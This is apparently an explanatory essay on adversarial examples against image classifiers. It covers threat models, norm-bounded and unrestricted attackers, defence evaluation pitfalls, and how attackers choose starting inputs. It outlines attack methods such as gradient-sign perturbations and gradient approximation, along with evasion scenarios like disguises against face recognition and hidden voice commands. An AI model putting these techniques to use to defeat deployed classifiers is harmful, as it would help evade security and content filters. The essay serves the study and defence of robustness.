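# Imperceptibility and the Starting Input: What Limits an Adversarial Attacker

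## What an adversarial example is, and why the attacker must be limited

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In a well-known demonstration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Another example is a spam email whose sender has misspelled the usual sales words so that a filter lets it through. Most research has dealt with cases like the panda and has put two limits on the attacker: the attacker must start from an input that someone else supplies, and people must not notice the changes. An attack on a model can work without obeying either limit. Researchers adopted the limits for several reasons, which do not all support the same limit.

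### Models, attackers and threat models

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label $y$. An attacker can instead change the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether a small increase or decrease raises the loss, and how fast. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes taking a picture of an airplane, finding the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

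Computing this gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, but recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. The goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The paper advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that survives an attacker with this knowledge (a white-box attacker) also survives one without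 it (a black-box attacker). The permitted actions are the inputs that the attacker is allowed and able to submit, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the action space. A required starting input and a ban on noticeable changes both restrict this space.

### The 2013 finding

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

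$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change over all $m$ pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so the team instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and searched over the weight until the network returned $l$.

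The search succeeded for every network and sample they tried. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while designed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, though the rate varied widely, with error rates between pairs of digit classifiers ranging from 2% to 87%.

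The paper presents this as a counter-intuitive property of neural networks. Researchers had assumed that a network which generalises well would correctly label anything very close to a training image. The finding contradicted that assumption, and it was surprising only because the change was so small. Gilmer and colleagues note that the early observations were not motivated by security.

Security researchers were already studying such attacks separately. NIST dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient method in 2013. A spammer wants an advertisement to arrive, which doesn't require the change to be small. Gilmer and colleagues trace the later focus on small changes to the 2013 result, and object that many papers then described such changes as a security threat without naming an attacker who needed them.

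### Competing definitions

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limit the term to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset". Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, likewise describe input data "modified very slightly", and add that in many cases a person does not notice the modification. The 2017 OpenAI article, which Ian Goodfellow also co-wrote, requires neither a small change nor an example from the dataset. It defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt this broad definition because they think what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. An advertisement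 drawn from scratch as an image to get past a spam filter is an adversarial example only under the broad definition.

The narrow definition requires both a starting input and a small change, but an input can meet the first condition without the second. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, separates the two. It defines an adversarial example as any input crafted to trigger a wrong answer, and calls it "grounded" if the attacker made it from a benign sample, however large the change.

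Official texts also disagree. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack on high-risk AI systems. One kind is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost word for word the 2017 definition. The glossary of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that causes misclassification or misbehaviour. This definition assumes a starting input but sets no limit on the change. The body of the document describes adversarial examples more narrowly, as similar to the original sample and "often" imperceptible or minimally changed.

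Read literally, the European definition covers an input built from scratch, while the American one, from NIST, does not. But NIST doesn't follow its own glossary strictly. Its real-world cases include people who wore masks or showed pictures of someone else to a face-recognition service, and a man in a mask is hard to describe as a "modified testing sample". The broader European definition is better for comparing limits on the attacker because it doesn't assume any.

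### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $A(x)$ for the action space of an attacker whose starting input is $x$, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)$$

The attacker searches the permitted inputs for the one on which the model does worst. A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure, with a function that takes an image and returns the set of permitted alterations. If the attacker has no starting input, the set of permitted inputs no longer depends on $x$, and someone has to determine the correct label of whatever the attacker submits.

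Nearly all defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, well over fifty, fill in $A(x)$ in the same way. These are the standard rules. The starting input is a random draw from the data, and the attacker may submit anything in a norm ball around it:

$$A(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

A norm measures the size of a change, and the subscript $p$ identifies which norm is used. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length used in 2013, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values changed. The bound $\varepsilon$ is fixed in advance. Jordan and colleagues give typical $\ell_\infty$ bounds of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A bound of 8/255 allows each pixel value to shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

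Why so little room is enough for an attacker is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The largest single change is still only $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows with $n$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that the gradient indicates:

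$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the permitted attack:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x'\in A(x)\big]$$

Some papers report the score's complement, an error rate. The score is directly related to the 2013 problem because, under the standard rules, a correctly classified input counts as robust exactly when the smallest change that produces any wrong label is larger than $\varepsilon$. The score is an average over the data and gives no guarantee for any particular input.

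Nobody can check every point in the ball, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues' method caused an error rate of 89.4% in one network. When they included adversarial examples in the training of a network of the same kind, the error rate was 17.9%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from 10.6% to 82.1%, but both figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the method takes a single step and a better search may find errors that it missed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. They also offer a partial check. An attacker with strictly more freedom can always imitate a weaker one, so if a defence scores better against the stronger attacker, the stronger attack was almost certainly incomplete.

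The phrase "starting point" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Gilmer and colleagues use it for the unmodified input the attacker receives, the starting input $x$ above. People who design attack algorithms use it for the place where a search begins. A gradient attack may start from several random positions inside the norm ball and keep the best result, which is called using random restarts. The Boundary Attack, which NIST describes as a random walk along the model's decision boundary, starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves towards the starting input. Changing the starting input changes the set of permitted inputs, $A(x)$, while changing where the search begins affects only how good a solution the attacker finds.

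### Why the attacker needs a limit

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the model's stored weights or corrupt the data pipeline. Research on adversarial examples rules this out by letting the attacker control only the input. That restriction is not enough if the correct label comes from the starting input. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a cat and the attacker may submit any image. If the attacker submits a photograph of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", this correct answer counts as an error because $y$ is still "cat". Even a perfect classifier or a person would have a robust accuracy of zero.

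One solution is to limit the change, and the other is to drop the inherited label and have someone judge each submitted input on its own. Gilmer and colleagues count an attacker who may submit anything as a legitimate case, for instance a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The correct answer there is "not the owner", whatever the thief holds up to the camera. The dog-for-cat argument therefore shows that something has to determine the correct answer, but not that every attacker must stay close to a starting input.

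The original argument for the norm bound was that it keeps the label fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a digital image often stores only 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently when they differ by less than that precision. For MNIST they allowed a far larger change, 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. By that standard, a change can be quite visible as long as the digit stays legible. But a norm bound does not always keep the label fixed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites a case in which an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and shower curtain is another valid label in the same dataset.

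Whether a change goes unnoticed depends on who is looking, so it is a separate question from whether the change alters what the object is. Passers-by can plainly see stickers on a stop sign, but it is still a stop sign. The limit on an attacker therefore needs to rule out the stickers if the attacker must go unnoticed, but not if the sign only has to remain a stop sign. Whether attackers outside the laboratory must go unnoticed depends on their circumstances and can't be settled mathematically.

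The norm ball is probably popular mainly because it makes measurement convenient. Every point in the ball is given the same label as its centre, so a computer can score millions of altered images without asking a person to judge any of them. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats. They still consider it well defined, and useful because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although success inside the ball does not imply success elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical. They say that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but that by 2018 the best solutions amounted to optimising the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

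## Five kinds of limit on what the attacker may submit

The norm ball is only one way to define the action space $A(x)$. Gilmer and colleagues describe five others, which depend on what a person would notice or what the input has to accomplish, not on a computed distance. The five differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what must be true of the input they submit.

### The five definitions

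Four functions are enough to write the definitions as sets. Let $X$ be the set of all inputs. Let $d(x,x')$ be the probability that a person comparing $x'$ with the starting input $x$ detects a difference, and let $c(x)$ be the particular thing a person sees in $x$, such as one specific cat. Let $r(x')$ equal 1 if a person who sees $x'$ alone takes it for a real input, and let $q(x')$ equal 1 if $x'$ carries the content or performs the function the attacker needs.

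| Limit | What the attacker may submit | As a set | Depends on $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A version of $x$ that nobody can tell from $x$ | $A_{\text{ind}}(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')=0\}$ | Yes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A version of $x$, however altered, that still shows the same particular thing | $A_{\text{pres}}(x)=\{x' : c(x')=c(x)\}$ | Yes |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real | $A_{\text{real}}=\{x' : r(x')=1\}$ | No |
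| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | $A_{\text{cont}}=\{x' : q(x')=1\}$ | No |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | $X$ | No |

Some attackers benefit from a change that people usually miss, even if they sometimes catch it. In that case indistinguishability is a matter of degree, and the condition becomes $d(x,x')\le\tau$ for some tolerance $\tau$.

A content-preserving attacker must submit an image of the same cat, while a content-constrained attacker may submit an image of any cat. Gilmer and colleagues credit a similar distinction to earlier work on spam, which separated spammers who want a particular message to get through from those who are satisfied if any message does. The content-constrained limit also covers inputs that no person needs to look at, such as malware that has to keep working. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review by Biggio and Roli,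 instead gives the malware attacker some initial samples and allows only certain changes to them, such as those that leave the code's intrusive function intact. Because this notation includes a starting input, it suits a malware author who edits an existing program better than one who writes a new program.

The functions $d$, $c$ and $r$ all stand for human judgements, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to compute whether a change preserves content. Fenaux and Kerschbaum try to give all five limits a common form by borrowing the "distinguisher" from cryptography. Theirs is a function $D$ with human-like abilities that should return 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for a benign one. An attack is perfectly hidden if $D$ returns 1 equally often for both:

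$$\big|\Pr_{x\leftarrow \text{adversarial}}[D(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\leftarrow \text{benign}}[D(x)=1]\big|=0$$

They consider this too strict for practice and also define a looser version, in which the gap only has to shrink as the number of inputs grows. They regard norms and other measures of similarity as approximations of $D$. But $D$ takes one image at a time, so it fits the non-suspicious limit much better than the others. A comparison with a starting input requires two images, and an image isn't adversarial just because it lacks the spammer's advertisement.

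### Which limits contain which

The five limits do not run in a single line from strict to loose. Under mild assumptions they form two chains with the same ends:

$$A_{\text{ind}}(x)\subseteq A_{\text{pres}}(x)\subseteq A_{\text{cont}}\subseteq X$$

$$A_{\text{ind}}(x)\subseteq A_{\text{real}}\subseteq X$$

If nobody can tell $x'$ from $x$, people must see the same content in both. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as an axiom, and it holds as long as people judge the content by looking. The step from $A_{\text{pres}}(x)$ to $A_{\text{cont}}$ works only if the starting input already has the required content. An attacker who needs a picture of a cat can start with one and preserve its content, but preserving the content of a holiday photograph does not produce an advertisement. In the second chain, an indistinguishable change gives a non-suspicious input only if the starting input looked real,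 which a random draw from ordinary data usually does.

Looking real and keeping the content are independent. A handwritten 7 on a background of random speckle is clearly still the same 7, but nobody would take it for an ordinary scan. A clean photograph of a different person looks real but shows the wrong person. Similarly, neither $A_{\text{real}}$ nor $A_{\text{cont}}$ contains the other. An image full of distorted sales text can look very odd and still advertise a product, while an ordinary holiday photograph looks real but advertises nothing.

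Gilmer and colleagues tried something close to the speckled 7 on a classifier by Madry and colleagues, then the best defence for MNIST under the standard rules with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3. They counted a pixel as background if it was more than two steps from any bright pixel, and let the attacker change the background freely. Robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack drew a line at a random angle on the image. It required no knowledge of the model and found an error after a median of six queries. The rule for finding the background works only for images like these, and on photographs an attacker might have to mark the background by hand. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a defence's success inside a norm ball is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who only has to preserve content.

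Researchers often call the looser attackers "unrestricted", but they don't all mean the same set. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, write $o(x)$ for the label that a human judge would give and $\mathcal{O}$ for the images on which the judge can give one. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are then

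$$\{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

They take $\mathcal{O}$ to be the images that look realistic to people, so their attacker is non-suspicious, and its images must also show one of the classes. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) keeps the formula but admits any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not, which makes the attacker content-constrained. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) gives the human judge two extra answers, one for natural images outside the listed classes and one for unnatural images, so that the definition can explicitly exclude noisy pictures. In *Natural Color Fool* (2022), the "unrestricted" attacker recolours an existing image, so it still has a starting input, and "unrestricted" seems to mean only that no norm bounds the change.

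Song and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from the extra freedom. They trained a generative model, a network that produces new images of a requested class, to make handwritten digits from scratch, and searched for ones that two certified defences misclassified. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated bound can make the model misclassify certain images. The stronger defence's proof covered 94.2% of the MNIST test set for changes of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Five paid workers labelled each generated image that fooled this defence, and their majority vote matched the intended digit for 88.8% of the images.

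The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is measured on given test images and the second on images that the team had already selected for fooling the classifier. Song and colleagues also point out that the original defence is not broken, since its proof concerned a different threat model. Carlini and colleagues state the general rule that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. A successful attack outside that model is still useful to know about, because the defence may be of limited use in practice.

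### Six attackers and the people who see their inputs

Gilmer and colleagues give at least one concrete example of an attacker for every limit except indistinguishability, for which they found no compelling case. They call these examples sketches, and none is a full security analysis. What the attacker can submit depends largely on what the person who sees or hears the input wants.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The viewers want the stream to get through, and they will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can enjoy the fight. Real pirates already make such changes. The attacker is therefore limited only by content preservation.

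Content preservation also limits someone who harasses a particular person by posting compromising images of them, because each image must clearly show that person. Viewers are bystanders who neither help the attacker nor try to stop them, but they can become opponents if the site lets users flag prohibited images. The site might also ban the uploader after the first failed attempt, so an attacker with a very large set of images that meet this requirement may get to try only a few.

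A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image is content-constrained. The spammer composes the whole image to avoid detection, so there is no starting input. The recipient is hard to class as ally, opponent or bystander, because the spammer needs recipients to read the message, but most don't want it and the filter works on their behalf. A strange-looking image does the spammer little harm if the offer is legible.

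In the voice assistant case, the listener is the attacker's opponent. The attacker hides a command, perhaps to unlock a security system, in a voicemail or a television advertisement, and the sound must seem innocuous to anyone in the room. The attack is non-suspicious only if someone is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. A spoken confirmation may alert the listener anyway, so an attacker who accepts that risk has little reason to disguise the sound, and the case looks unconstrained. It is also unclear which sounds count as innocuous. One experiment used commands that people could not understand, and another altered a clean recording so slightly that the result was 99% similar to the original. Whether a listener would find a short burst of noise more suspicious than an altered recording depends on where the device is.

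In the banned visitor example, which also involves an opponent, a group of people whose faces are on a blacklist wants to get any one member past face-recognition cameras. Guards watch the entrance, but they don't know the banned faces and check only that each visitor's face is visible and that nobody behaves suspiciously. Any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face will get past the guards, even if it doesn't resemble the wearer. The wearer's own face would be a meaningful starting input only if the defender had seen it before the wearer put on the disguise. Without guards, the group would be unconstrained.

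A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone has no observer to worry about and may show the camera anything, but must build a physical object that the phone will accept. Gilmer and colleagues treat such practical obstacles separately, since they can arise under any of the five limits.

The two chains match two things that attackers may need from people. The boxing fan, the person who sees the abusive image and the recipient of spam must recognise the content, while the guard and the listener must not find the input's appearance suspicious. An indistinguishable change to a suitable starting input would meet both needs, but none of these six attackers needs to make one.

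### Hardness inversion

Knowing which limits contain which also helps to detect badly tested defences. Suppose that $A(x)\subseteq B(x)$ for every starting input, and that the correct label $y$ is the same under both limits. Then

$$\Pr\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x'\in B(x)\big]\ \le\ \Pr\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x'\in A(x)\big]$$

because the freer attacker can always imitate the other. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for published results that appear to violate this inequality, which suggest that the search through the larger set missed some errors.

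The same reasoning applies to an attacker's knowledge and goals. A white-box attacker can ignore what they know and behave like a black-box attacker. An untargeted attacker succeeds whenever a targeted one does, so a defence should never score better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. But the reasoning works only when one attacker can do everything the other can. That isn't true of non-suspicious and content-preserving attackers, so a defence may score higher against either one without anyone having made a mistake.

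Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified a common cause of such results. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls even though inputs that would fool the model still exist. A black-box attack that doesn't use the gradient may do better, producing an inversion.

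To attack models with steps that have no usable gradient, the team ran the model normally to get its answer, then replaced those steps with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient. With this and two related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, always within the threat model stated in each defence's original paper.

Athalye and colleagues list several other warning signs:

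- a single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps
- random sampling inside the norm ball finds errors that the gradient attack missed
- a larger $\varepsilon$ does not make the attack more successful
- an attack with no bound on the change still fails on some inputs.

The last of these applies only if the correct label comes from the starting input, as in the earlier example of a dog submitted in place of a cat.

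The absence of an inversion proves little, since all the attacks in an evaluation may be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. The evaluator modifies the defended model slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it. The paper applied the test to thirteen defences. Later attacks had already broken eleven of them, and the paper broke the other two. Test scores rose for every defence when a stronger attack replaced the original one. One model's robust accuracy fell from 32.32% under the attack its designers had used to 0.71% under the strongest alternative.

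Poor testing is still common. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, often because evaluations lack rigour. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) cites a survey by Suya and colleagues in which failure to test against strong enough attackers is a recurring problem. The paper adds that an attack has to work only once, while people expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and attackers.

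### A contest without a starting input

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles and the attacker does not have to start from a given image. They chose this task because people can reliably label any image for it, models already do it perfectly on ordinary photographs, and a hand-written program without machine learning probably could not. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that attackers may submit any image because human labellers judge each one.

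Let $h(x')$ be the label of an image if all labellers agree on it. The action space is

$$A=\{x' : h(x')\in\{\text{bird},\text{bicycle}\}\}$$

A defending model may output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It loses as soon as an attacker finds a confident mistake, which is an image in $A$ that the model assigns to the other class.

Brown and colleagues call these attackers unconstrained, but in the terms of the 2018 taxonomy they are content-constrained, because the image has to show a bird or a bicycle. Without such a condition, an attacker could submit pure static, for which neither "bird" nor "bicycle" is correct, and the contest would need another rule for what counts as an error. This problem does not arise in the stolen-phone case, where every input has a correct answer.

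At least three labellers say whether each image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. They may answer "definitely" only if confident that no other labeller would disagree. The object must fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings and toys don't count, though a photorealistic rendering does. If any labeller is unsure, the organisers reject the image. These rules exclude many pictures that people would recognise at once, such as a bicycle partly behind a tree, but they make the remaining labels hard to dispute. A defender who still disagrees can appeal to a review board.

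A model that always abstained would never make a confident mistake, so the rules require each model to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. A model may abstain on anything an attacker submits. Attackers get the model and all its code. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, and attackers would share the other half in smaller prizes for breaking defences.

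The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, which produced 1,000 images altered within an $\ell_\infty$ ball, 1,000 altered by rotation and shifting, and 100 made with the Boundary Attack. Brown and colleagues warned that success in the warm-up would not mean much, and built a trivial defence to show this. It adds random noise to the input and rounds the model's output probabilities to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and the rounding hides the small changes in output that the $\ell_\infty$ attack uses to estimate a gradient. The defence stops both attacks without making the model any better at recognising birds.

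The leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, shows rapid progress on the warm-up. In September 2018 an undefended image classifier scored 100% on clean images but 1.6% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 4.0% under the Boundary Attack. In December 2019 an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test. All of these scores allow the model to abstain on a fifth of the images. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note on a copy of the repository's front page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

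The full contest appears never to have opened. Good First Issue, another software index, lists the repository's last change as 17 September 2020 in a record dated December 2025. The perfect score therefore covers only the images that known methods produced, and does not show how well the model would have done against attackers who could study it and compose their own pictures.

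## Where the starting input comes from

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives one starting input, drawn at random from the data. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs justification, since an attacker might instead choose the input or have none. The input's origin matters because the action space $A(x)$ depends on $x$. An attacker who can pick from thousands of photographs has a much better chance of success than one who must work on a single photograph, even if both may make the same changes.

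### Six origins

| Origin of the starting input | Example | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | The usual research setting | $A(x)$, for whichever $x$ chance supplies |
| A free choice from a stock $S$ | Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social media site | $\bigcup_{x\in S}A(x)$ |
| The attacker's own fixed object | A driver's number plate | $A(x_0)$ |
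| An object that belongs to others, who know it | The stop sign at one particular junction | $A(x_0)$, but people may compare the result with $x_0$ |
| Nothing | An advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch | A set that does not depend on any $x$ |
| Inputs the attacker has not seen | Pictures that a camera will take tomorrow | Each $x$ with the same prepared change |

A stock of starting inputs widens the attacker's action space, because the attacker may submit anything allowed from any item in the stock. Gilmer and colleagues say that every illicit image is a potential starting input for the person with objectionable pictures, and that tests of a defence should take this into account.

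An attacker with one fixed object can't try a different starting input, so robust accuracy, which is an average over many inputs, is a poor guide to this attacker's chances. But several people with one object each may, as a group, have several inputs to choose from. The group of banned visitors, for example, can choose which member to disguise.

If the object belongs to someone else, its owner may notice a change that a stranger would miss, which can narrow the action space. This also applies to text that an attacker plants in another person's document, at least if the owner reads it again. An attacker who starts from nothing does not face this restriction and is limited only by the required content or appearance. Malware writers have similar freedom even when they reuse old code. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware writer would only edit a randomly sampled malicious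 program.

The attacker who has not seen the inputs has the least room, because one change must work on all of them.

### Spam research and the cost of a change

Early research on spam filters also measured distance from a starting message, but for a different reason. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Changing feature $i$ of a message from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ costs the spammer $W_i(x_i,x'_i)$, and getting the message through brings a gain $U$. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that defeats the filter and makes them only if they are worth the money:

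$$\sum_i W_i(x_i,x'_i) < U$$

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the starting message the "ideal instance". This is the message $x^a$ that the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending a different message $x$ is a weighted distance from it:

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

The spammer sends test messages to look for the lowest-cost message that gets through the filter. If all the weights $a_i$ are equal, the cost is proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm of the change, the sum of its absolute values, so the formula closely resembles the standard rules. But the recipient never sees $x^a$ and has no reason to care how far the delivered message is from it. The distance matters to the spammer because an advertisement that no longer names the product clearly will sell less of it.

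Barreno and colleagues described a spammer who is content if any message arrives. In Lowd and Meek's terms, this spammer has many ideal instances and can use whichever one needs the least change to get past the filter.

Biggio and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, replaced the cost with a fixed limit. If $g(x)$ is the score by which a detector judges how malicious an input looks, the attacker solves

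$$\min_x g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is a distance chosen to suit the application, not the probability of detection it stood for earlier. In the experiments on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add objects but not remove them, because removing one might break the file.

This limit already has the form of a norm ball, but it represents how much change the attacker is willing or able to make, not what a person would notice. A spammer who stands to earn more will accept larger changes, but the larger reward doesn't make a visible change harder to see. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some of the older security research from their criticism, including a spam paper that limited the number of changes, as some perturbation papers do, but gave a realistic justification for the limit.

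### When someone can make the comparison

The guards have never seen the disguised visitors' bare faces. More generally, this case suggests that when an attacker wants to go unnoticed, distance from the starting input matters only if an observer has seen that input or can obtain it. Otherwise, nobody can compare the starting input with the altered one.

The number plate fits the principle well. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal that drivers might alter their plates to mislead traffic cameras. They concede that such a driver would want the altered plate to resemble the original in case the police stop the car for another reason. An officer can look up the registered number, so the original is available for comparison. But the officer will compare letters and digits, so a plate could differ from the original in many pixels and still pass.

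The pirated boxing match shows that an observer's access to the original is not enough to make distance from it matter. The rights holder can compare the stream with the original broadcast, but a close resemblance does not protect the pirate, because an exact copy is what the rights holder is looking for. Distance from the original matters only if the observer would also object to the difference.

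People who know what a standardised object such as a road sign or banknote should look like can check it for changes without having seen the original. For example, most drivers who pass a particular stop sign have never seen it before, but they can compare it with the standard design. Cats have no standard design, so a person who sees an altered photograph of an unfamiliar cat can judge only whether it looks like a real photograph.

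The principle concerns only concealment. Distance can still matter because the attacker loses something by making changes, as in the spam models, or because a small change makes it easier to keep the correct label unchanged. A small change to an ordinary photograph is also a convenient way to produce another ordinary-looking photograph, but the attacker is free to use other methods.

### The value of choosing

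Suppose that an attack succeeds on a share $r$ of inputs. One random draw then fails with probability $1-r$, and $n$ independent draws all fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_n = 1-(1-r)^n$$

A robust accuracy of 74%, roughly what the best CIFAR-10 models have reached, corresponds to $r=0.26$. An attacker succeeds about a quarter of the time with one draw and about 95% of the time with ten. The same formula applies to an attacker who changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary mistake. A model with a test error of 5% makes at least one error on ten unaltered inputs about 40% of the time.

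| Share of inputs that work | Success with one draw | Success with ten draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 95% | 10 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Successive frames of one video violate this assumption, because an attack that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. Differences between attackers violate it too. Suppose the attack never works on the inputs that half of all attackers have, and works 52% of the time on the inputs that the other half have. A single draw succeeds 26% of the time on average, but ten draws succeed only about half the time, because half of the attackers can never succeed. When the success rate varies between attackers, the calculation overstates how much repeated attempts help on average.

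A defender can also limit the number of attempts, for instance by banning a user after the first failure. This works only if the attacker has to try inputs on the real system. An attacker who has a copy of the model can test the whole stock in private and submit only an input that works, so $n$ is the number of items in the stock, not the number of submissions. With 1,000 independent items and $r=0.01$, the chance that at least one works is above 99.99%. Because the attacker needs only one input that works, a defender who raises the model's average robustness without fixing its weakest cases may achieve very little.

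### Finding the weak inputs cheaply

An attacker without a copy of the model can still estimate which inputs are weak. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who wants as many successes as possible from a pool of starting inputs (seeds), using few queries. The attacker can't see inside the target model but receives its full prediction scores and has other models trained for the same task.

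The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker uses the local models to create an adversarial example from each seed, and tries each example once on the target. The attacker starts with the seeds that needed few steps on the local models, on the assumption that they are easy to attack on any model. In the second phase, the attacker runs a longer search against the target for the seeds that failed, starting with those whose scores already came closest to an error.

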